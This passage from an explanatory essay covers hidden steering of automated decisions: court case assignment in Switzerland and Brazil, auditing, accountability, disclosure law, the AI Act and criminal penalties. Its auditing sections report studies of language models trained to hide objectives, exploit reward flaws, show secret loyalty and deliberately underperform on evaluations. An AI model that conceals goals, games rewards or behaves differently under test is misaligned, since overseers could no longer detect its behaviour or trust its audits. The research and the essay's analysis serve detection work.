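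Still, the study describes a system that would have been easy to abuse. People changed 39% of the panels after the first assignment, which is when a change looks most suspicious. They often gave the native-speaker rule as the reason, although the language of a case is known from the start. Perhaps staff let the software choose first and then corrected it. Over the 11 years, 119 people used the software. Under the court's rules, the presidents of its divisions and chambers are supposed to form the panels, but since 2012 about 70% of the logins used to form them have belonged to other staff, mainly in the registry.

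Practice also varied widely within the court. Büchel, Kiener and colleagues (2021), in *Online Anhang*, report that one chamber chose judges by hand in 18% of cases, while the figure for cases about administrative assistance to the United States was 78%. The higher figure alone doesn't show steering, because a unit with unusual cases may need more exceptions. In the median case, only six judges met the criteria for leading the panel, so a test that gave all 70 judges an equal chance would have found suspicious patterns even without steering.

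Something like this may have happened in 2018. According to a legal review published by the court itself (Bundesverwaltungsgericht, 2023), a complainant used statistics to accuse the court of serious manipulation. He argued that there was almost no chance a computer had formed its panels at random. The Federal Supreme Court rejected the accusation, explaining that manual changes rested on objective criteria. The complainant may well have been right that the panels weren't random, but the software wouldn't have produced random panels even without manual changes.

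Parliament's evaluation unit, the Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle, also looked at how the federal courts assign cases. According to the legal review, it found no sign that anyone was deliberately using case assignment to influence judgments. This is only mildly reassuring, because the evaluation did not cover the panels in individual cases. The evaluators also noticed that the court stored data on changed panels but didn't analyse it systematically.

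Bühlmann (2022), in *Spruchkörperbildung und Geschäftsverteilung an den eidgenössischen Gerichten*, summarises a newspaper report that a judge at the court was accused of abuse of office for rearranging a panel on which he sat. Even if the allegation is true, no statistical test would detect one rearranged panel among 47,291.

According to the Bundesverwaltungsgericht's press release *Analyse zur Spruchkörperbildung liegt vor* (2023), the 2023 review concluded that the court's way of forming panels was lawful and suitable. Parliament's oversight committees, the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen (2024), later welcomed more detailed rules and better reporting at the federal courts, but said not every court had followed all their recommendations.

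### Brazil's Supreme Court

Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern (2019), in *Assessing randomness in case assignment*, studied Brazil's Supreme Court, which says that a secret algorithm assigns its cases at random, taking into account workloads, past assignments and related cases. The judge who gets a case can sometimes decide it alone, so the assignment matters a great deal. Public interest grew when the judge in charge of the Car Wash corruption cases died while the court was hearing them.

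The researchers had counts for 628,819 cases that the court assigned to its 11 seats between 2008 and 2017. An equal split would have given each seat 9.1% of the cases, but one seat received 13.4% and another 7.3%. Some of this variation is expected, because the court's president takes no part in the ordinary draw and a seat can stay empty after a judge retires. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate each seat's chance of getting a new case while it was available.

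The chances were still unequal in nearly every type of case. Most of the differences were too small to matter in practice, but in some types of case certain seats had a noticeably higher chance. Marcondes and colleagues didn't conclude that the assignment process was biased, because their data didn't show which cases had gone straight to a judge who already had a related one, or how busy each judge was at the time. Either could explain the differences.

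The result is also less alarming than it sounds because the dataset is so large. One type of appeal accounted for 229,036 cases. If a seat got 10% of these instead of 9.1%, it would be about 15 standard deviations above its equal share, and a small quirk in how the software balances workloads could cause that. A test on this many cases will detect almost any departure from equal chances, including innocent ones. It could still miss the few cases that a minister cares about, because steering five cases out of hundreds of thousands would barely change a seat's share.

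The Swiss researchers could separate human choices from automatic ones because they had the software's logs, but Marcondes and colleagues could only compare totals. They argue that historical statistics aren't enough to determine whether a court assigned a particular case fairly, and that courts should design their systems to be auditable from the start.

### Searching a model for a hidden objective

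An auditor who can use a decision system herself can invent test cases instead of waiting for revealing ones to come in. Suppose she is testing the bid-scoring model that secretly adds two points to one company's bids. She submits the same bid twice, changing only the company's name. If each score varies randomly by about five points, the difference between two scores varies by about seven. Over 100 pairs, the average difference is uncertain by about 0.7 points, so a two-point gap would be nearly three times the uncertainty.

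It is hard for the auditor to know which company to test. If she tests all 300 possible bidders, there is about a 50% chance that an unbiased model will seem to favour at least one of them this much by luck. She could run more pairs for the suspicious ones, but a model might favour a company only under conditions that her invented bids never meet.

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic tested whether auditors could find a model's hidden objective without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues describe training a language model to exploit flaws in the systems that scored its answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of auditors then investigated the model, and three found the objective, a result also reported in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three could examine the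 model's internal workings and its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages and read the replies.

That result suggests access matters, but four teams are too few to show which kind. The successful teams had two advantages at once, and they may also have been more skilled or luckier.

Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test, *AuditBench*, which contains 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. One of the behaviours is a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in discussions of policy, which is close to the secret loyalty that a government might fear. An AI auditor questions a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The researchers count an audit as successful if any of the ten is right. This standard is generous, because a list of ten companies that a model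 might favour wouldn't help an agency much.

With ordinary conversation alone, the AI auditor succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool, which raised this to 58%, used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue as plain text instead of answering as an assistant. Tools that read or altered the model's internal calculations helped with some models but never did as well as the best tools that did neither. One of the internal tools, meant to make models more honest, often made them report faults they didn't have, and the auditor's success rate fell to 22%.

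The training method mattered just as much. Some models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from examples of it. The hardest to audit had learned from examples and then received stricter training against disclosing the behaviour. The auditor succeeded with these models 22% of the time on average, and no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. A developer who wanted to hide a preference would presumably train a model this way.

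These results seem to conflict with Anthropic's exercise, where the teams with inside access won, possibly because those teams had the training data, which the tools in *AuditBench* did not include. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning secretly loyal models from outside revealed nothing until the auditors knew whom the models favoured. Checks of the training data did better. An agency that can negotiate only one kind of access should therefore probably ask for the training data, though it would have to trust the provider to hand over all of it.

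Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise more diffusely in training. Their main results also come from a single base model. An audit that finds no hidden objective is therefore weak evidence that the model has none, especially if the auditor could only chat with it. Even the best outside method in *AuditBench* requires the provider to let auditors use the model without its usual chat format.

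### When the audited party knows about the test

All these methods work less well if the person under suspicion can prepare for them. A registrar who knows that the court investigates any judge with 33 sensitive cases can give her preferred judge only 32. She can also steer routine cases away from that judge so that the yearly total looks normal. The researcher can make this harder by keeping her list of sensitive cases secret. If she publishes a commitment to the list before she looks at the assignments, she can later show that she didn't choose the cases to fit her suspicion.

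A provider can also prepare for an audit. Suppose an auditor sends the invented agency's system 500 test claims in one afternoon, all from the same office. The provider could recognise them and apply the approved cut-off of 70, so the system would pass every test while real households in one district still faced a cut-off of 40. The model itself might also behave differently under test. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier exercise in which access from outside wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on evaluations.

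The auditor could send her test claims through the public website, a few at a time, but this is hard because each invented household needs a matching record at the tax office. She could instead take real claims that the agency has already decided and submit copies of them in an announced test. If the system pays a copy but refused the original, supposedly under the same version, the provider has to explain the difference.

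## Who must answer for a steered decision

Suppose the invented agency's system refused the household's claim but pays a copy of it. When the household asks who is responsible, the agency says the system found an income mismatch. The provider says it only supplies software and the agency decides how to use it. Both point out that a named official approved the refusal. The official says her screen showed "refuse" and she had four and a half minutes to decide. Even if all of this is true, nobody has told the household about the person who moved the cut-off.

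Green argues that agencies and vendors praise an algorithm to take credit when it works, and point to human review to blame staff when it fails. They can do this without hiding anything. Green's example is Austria's public employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When the public raised concerns, the service called the algorithm a mere "second opinion" that a human has to review.

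### The nearest human

Elish (2019) took the term in her title, *Moral Crumple Zones*, from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In the accidents she studies, blaming the nearest operator protects the technology instead and deflects attention from people who control it at a distance.

One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where over a third of a reactor's uranium core melted. The operators made it worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. But no instrument showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Two days earlier, a worker had left a valve closed after a test, and nothing in the control room showed its position. Managers had also known about a clogging problem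 for weeks and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a headline.

Elish accepts that the operators' actions contributed to the accident, but objects that they were blamed far out of proportion to their control. The benefits official is in a similar position if an engineer has altered the income figure on her screen. But Elish chose well-known accidents to explain a concept, so her examples don't show how often the nearest human takes the blame. Nobody was secretly steering the reactor, whereas in a steered decision the misplaced blame also protects someone who meant to cause the result.

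### Is a named official better than none?

One could object that a named official is still better than nobody. The household can complain about her, and a court can question her under oath. She has a reason to read the file, and she can refuse to sign. If the letters carry no name, the household may be told only that "the system decided".

The objection is good, provided her signature covers only what she could check. She could certify that she compared both incomes on her screen with the legal limit. She would then be answerable for that check, but not for a figure an engineer had altered. A manager could certify each month that he looked up the cut-off in the live system and found it was 70. Someone at the provider could sign the list of people who used privileged access. If anyone then lowered the cut-off for a whole month, at least one of these people would have signed something false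 or failed to check it.

Green takes a similar view of the staff. He would still hold them accountable, but less so if the agency shouldn't have been using the algorithm or if nobody could reasonably have expected staff to oversee it.

The household shouldn't have to wait for any of this. The agency chose the system and used it under its own authority, so it should pay the household even if nobody finds out who moved the cut-off. Otherwise, the household would get nothing whenever the operator stayed hidden. After paying, the agency can try to recover the money from the provider.

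### Approval before use

Green's alternative, institutional oversight, would make agency leaders answer for a system before it makes any decisions. The agency would first have to justify the system in writing. Green would ban some uses outright, such as police facial recognition. For other uses, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how far people can trust the algorithm, which depends on rigorous tests and access to its code and training data.

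Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most decisions that need little discretion, such as checking an income against a legal limit, and he warns that too much human involvement could make these decisions worse. When a decision needs a lot of discretion, such as choosing which of two families gets the only vacant flat, he would leave it to people by default and bring in even a trustworthy algorithm only if research shows that it helps them.

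If the agency promises human review, it also has to show that the review works. Green proposes laboratory experiments, first with laypeople and then with the kind of officials who will review the decisions, followed by monitoring once the system is in use. None of the policies he surveyed required an agency to test people and algorithm together before adopting a system.

The agency then publishes its justification, and the public or a democratically accountable body has to approve it. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on the uses and impacts of a surveillance technology. The city council discusses the report in public before it approves or rejects the plan. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests notice-and-comment, the American procedure in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments and explains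 how its final rule responds to them. This is weaker than the Cambridge model because the agency makes the final decision.

All this takes money and time. If the invented agency's five officials spent two weeks in a trial, about 5,000 claims would wait. Agencies could share results, but Green himself notes that officials' responses to an algorithm depend on local details, so a trial in one city may not be much use to another. Delay can also hurt the people the review is meant to protect. If a new system would prevent 100 wrong refusals a month, a six-month review would leave 600 households without money they are entitled to.

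Agencies are also tempted to call every change "maintenance" to avoid delay. One solution is to approve the definition of maintenance together with the system, and to let urgent repairs lapse after 30 days unless the approving body accepts them.

Political capture is harder to fix. The council's majority may want fewer payments, or the provider may be a large local employer. People with time and lawyers will probably send most of the comments. Green concedes that robust public participation is still "an open challenge". But even a captured council has to approve a cut-off of 40 in public, and the household can then challenge it.

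This procedure gives an auditor an approved version to compare with the live one, but it doesn't stop someone from moving the cut-off after the vote. If such a procedure had covered changes to ICE's risk tool, ICE would have had to announce in advance that it was removing "release".

### Powers that can force disclosure

Someone still has to obtain the evidence, and the powers available for doing so vary widely in whether they reach a hidden operator or only the official system.

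| Power | What it can bring out | Does it reach a hidden operator? |
|---|---|---|
| Court order | Logs, contracts, messages and sworn testimony, including the provider's | Yes, if someone can afford to sue and the judge allows a broad enough request |
| Freedom-of-information suit | Records the agency holds | Only if the operator left a trace in them; otherwise just the official system and its results |
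| Data-protection request | A person's own data and an explanation of how the system used it | Seldom, though it can expose a result that the official rules don't explain |
| Public auditor | Settings, access lists and logs for thousands of cases | Yes, if the auditor examines the live system; private phone calls are usually out of reach |
| Algorithm register | The agency's own description of its system | No, but it gives others something to compare with practice |
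| Whistleblower | Whatever that person saw, including unrecorded instructions | Yes, but nobody can count on one coming forward |

Courts can uncover the most. The Horizon litigation exposed Fujitsu's remote access to branch accounts, which no register of government software would have shown. But it took 555 claimants to bring that case. A freedom-of-information suit can be brought on less suspicion, and one produced the data in the Velesaca case, but such a suit can only obtain records that someone made.

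A whistleblower may be the only source of evidence that a minister phoned an engineer. Richard Roll, who described remote access to Horizon, had worked for Fujitsu, not the Post Office. Protecting only civil servants would therefore leave out many of the people who could see a change to a system. The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive also covers people who work for contractors and suppliers, if they report breaches of the EU laws it lists, including those on procurement and data protection.

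### The right to an explanation

In an Austrian dispute over a data-protection request, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a customer was entitled to an explanation that let her understand and challenge an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit standing as insufficient, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court's press release on the Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment.

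The explanation has to cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

The phrase "actually applied" helps someone facing a steered decision, because a description of the official rules doesn't satisfy it. If the invented agency didn't know that someone had lowered the cut-off, it would explain in good faith that the system refuses claims scoring 70 or more, and that this household scored 45. The household still wouldn't know who interfered, but it could show a court that the explanation is inconsistent with the refusal.

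The Austrian customer could point to a similar contradiction. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested very good credit standing, but the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Court said the company would have to explain such a difference if the national court established it. Nothing in the judgment suggests that anyone secretly steered her score.

This right doesn't cover every case. The judgment concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, so an agency whose officials approve each claim may argue that the judgment doesn't apply, although *SCHUFA* weakens that argument. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system's output, including those a person makes. A company that loses a public tender can't rely on either right, because the GDPR protects data about people and the AI Act's list of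 high-risk uses doesn't include procurement.

### What the AI Act will ask of agencies

That list does include deciding who gets public benefits, along with certain uses in migration, policing and the courts. A public agency that deploys such a system will have to:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system performs
- give oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it
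- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative
- assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it
- register its use in an EU database, part of which is closed to the public for policing and migration
- tell people that it uses the system to make or help make decisions about them

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. That year's Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. High-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, systems that public authorities were already using had until August 2030 to comply, unless somebody significantly changed their design. This gave agencies that wanted to avoid the duties a reason to buy systems early.

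The duties mostly cover the official system. An agency could name a well-trained overseer and publish a careful assessment while an engineer lowers the cut-off. The Act treats anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider, with a provider's obligations. In principle this could include a hidden operator, but it is unclear whether changing one number counts as a substantial modification. An authority would have to find the operator first. Each member state also decides to what extent its public bodies can be fined.

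In the United States, the rules for federal agencies came sooner but are easier to undo. A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office gave agencies until April 2026 to meet requirements to test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and offer people a way to appeal. This resembles the first half of Green's proposal but lacks the second, because an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements. A later administration can withdraw the memorandum, and people harmed by a system can't sue under it.

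Green cites Washington State, which lets public agencies use facial recognition in certain cases if high-impact decisions get "meaningful human review". A 2023 Connecticut law requires an inventory of the AI systems that state agencies use. Neither rule is aimed at someone who secretly alters a system's results.

### Making interference a crime

Article 376-1 of Ukraine's criminal code punishes illegal interference with automated systems in the justice system, including the software that assigns cases to judges. As first enacted, the offence covered officials with access who deliberately entered false information or entered information late, as well as outsiders who broke in. A registrar who holds a file back until the unwanted judges are on leave might therefore commit a crime without altering any data.

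Insiders are harder to prosecute under American law. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't "exceeded authorized access" under the main federal computer crime law, whatever his motive. Intentionally damaging data without authorisation is a separate crime under the same law, so an engineer who falsifies an income figure might still be guilty. But prosecutors would have to show that his permission to maintain the system didn't cover the change.

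It is less clear how well the Ukrainian offence works in practice. Моісеєв (2026) cites figures from the prosecutor general's office in his doctoral dissertation, *Основи методики розслідування незаконного втручання в роботу автоматизованих систем*. The authorities registered 267 proceedings under Article 376-1 between 2020 and April 2026. They sent 34 of these to court, about one in eight, including 19 in 2023 alone. Моісеєв considers this rate extremely low, but some of the other proceedings may have concerned innocent faults, which he says investigators find hard to tell apart from crimes.

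Part of the difficulty is that offenders cover their tracks. He writes that they use colleagues' accounts, alter or delete logs, write official documents that seem to justify a change, stage technical failures and shift the blame to other staff.

Transparency International Ukraine's *A leaky registry* describes a lawyer from the Kyiv region who allegedly used a judge's credentials to read sealed rulings about his clients in Ukraine's register of court decisions, then warned them of planned investigative steps. Prosecutors charged him under a different article on automated systems. The allegation concerns leaked information rather than a steered ruling, but the same credentials might have let him do more than read.

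Ukrainian lawyers also disagree about what counts as interference. Anti-corruption investigators and prosecutors used Article 376-1 against Kyiv lawyers suspected of illegally accessing closed decisions. Yuriy Sukhov, a lawyer quoted in UNN's *Much ado about nothing, but is there a crime*, argues that the provision covers changing, destroying or blocking information, but not merely viewing it. On his reading, it still covers someone who lowers a cut-off, but might not cover someone who only studies the override log to learn which refusals officials question.

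### Secrets and closed inspections

An agency that has to disclose its records may object that cheats would learn to keep their mismatch score at 69, that rivals would copy the provider's model, or that attackers would get a map of the agency's network. These are fair reasons to keep some records from the public, but they hardly justify withholding the history of the cut-off from a judge or an auditor, since the names of the people who changed it are of little use to a rival or a cheat.

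Under the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, a company that considers information protected, as a trade secret or as other people's data, must give it to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests in that case. The Court held that EU data-protection law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access if it would compromise a business or trade secret.

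An expert in the Austrian case said that checking the company's explanation would require at least the customer's data, the formula and the value she got for each factor. He also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court didn't order that list, but a similar one would be especially useful for finding a hidden operator. A judge could use it to see whether the agency treated other districts differently, which a household can't tell from its own score alone.

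A closed inspection, like sealed rules, requires the household to trust whoever looks inside, and few judges could examine the software without an expert. The inspector should copy the settings and logs from the live system herself, because the person who prepares a file for her may be the person she is investigating. She can still publish a useful finding without revealing either number, such as "The cut-off in use in September was not the approved one."

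### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor chosen and paid by the provider has a reason to please it, since the provider can hire someone else next year. If the agency chooses the auditor instead, the agency's head may be the person who wanted fewer payments. The AI Act doesn't solve this, because for benefits systems and most of the other listed uses, the provider assesses its own compliance without any outside body.

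An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that how auditors are paid affects their honesty. Factories normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the real figures were higher. Esther Duflo and her colleagues had auditors assigned to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had some of their readings rechecked. The auditors became more truthful, and the factories polluted less. The conflict of interest is much the same when auditors check software, though a secret change to software is harder to measure than smoke.

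Governments could copy this by charging providers a fee and having a national audit office choose the auditor by lot. A minister would find it harder to dismiss an audit office that answers to parliament than a contractor, though a governing majority may still choose the office's head or cut its budget. A long fixed term and a duty to publish would help guard against this. The agency would also need a contract that gives the auditor access to the provider's machines, or she may see only what the provider sends her.

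Nobody with privileged access to the system should have a say in who audits it or when. In the Iowa lottery case, the director of security rigged the draws.
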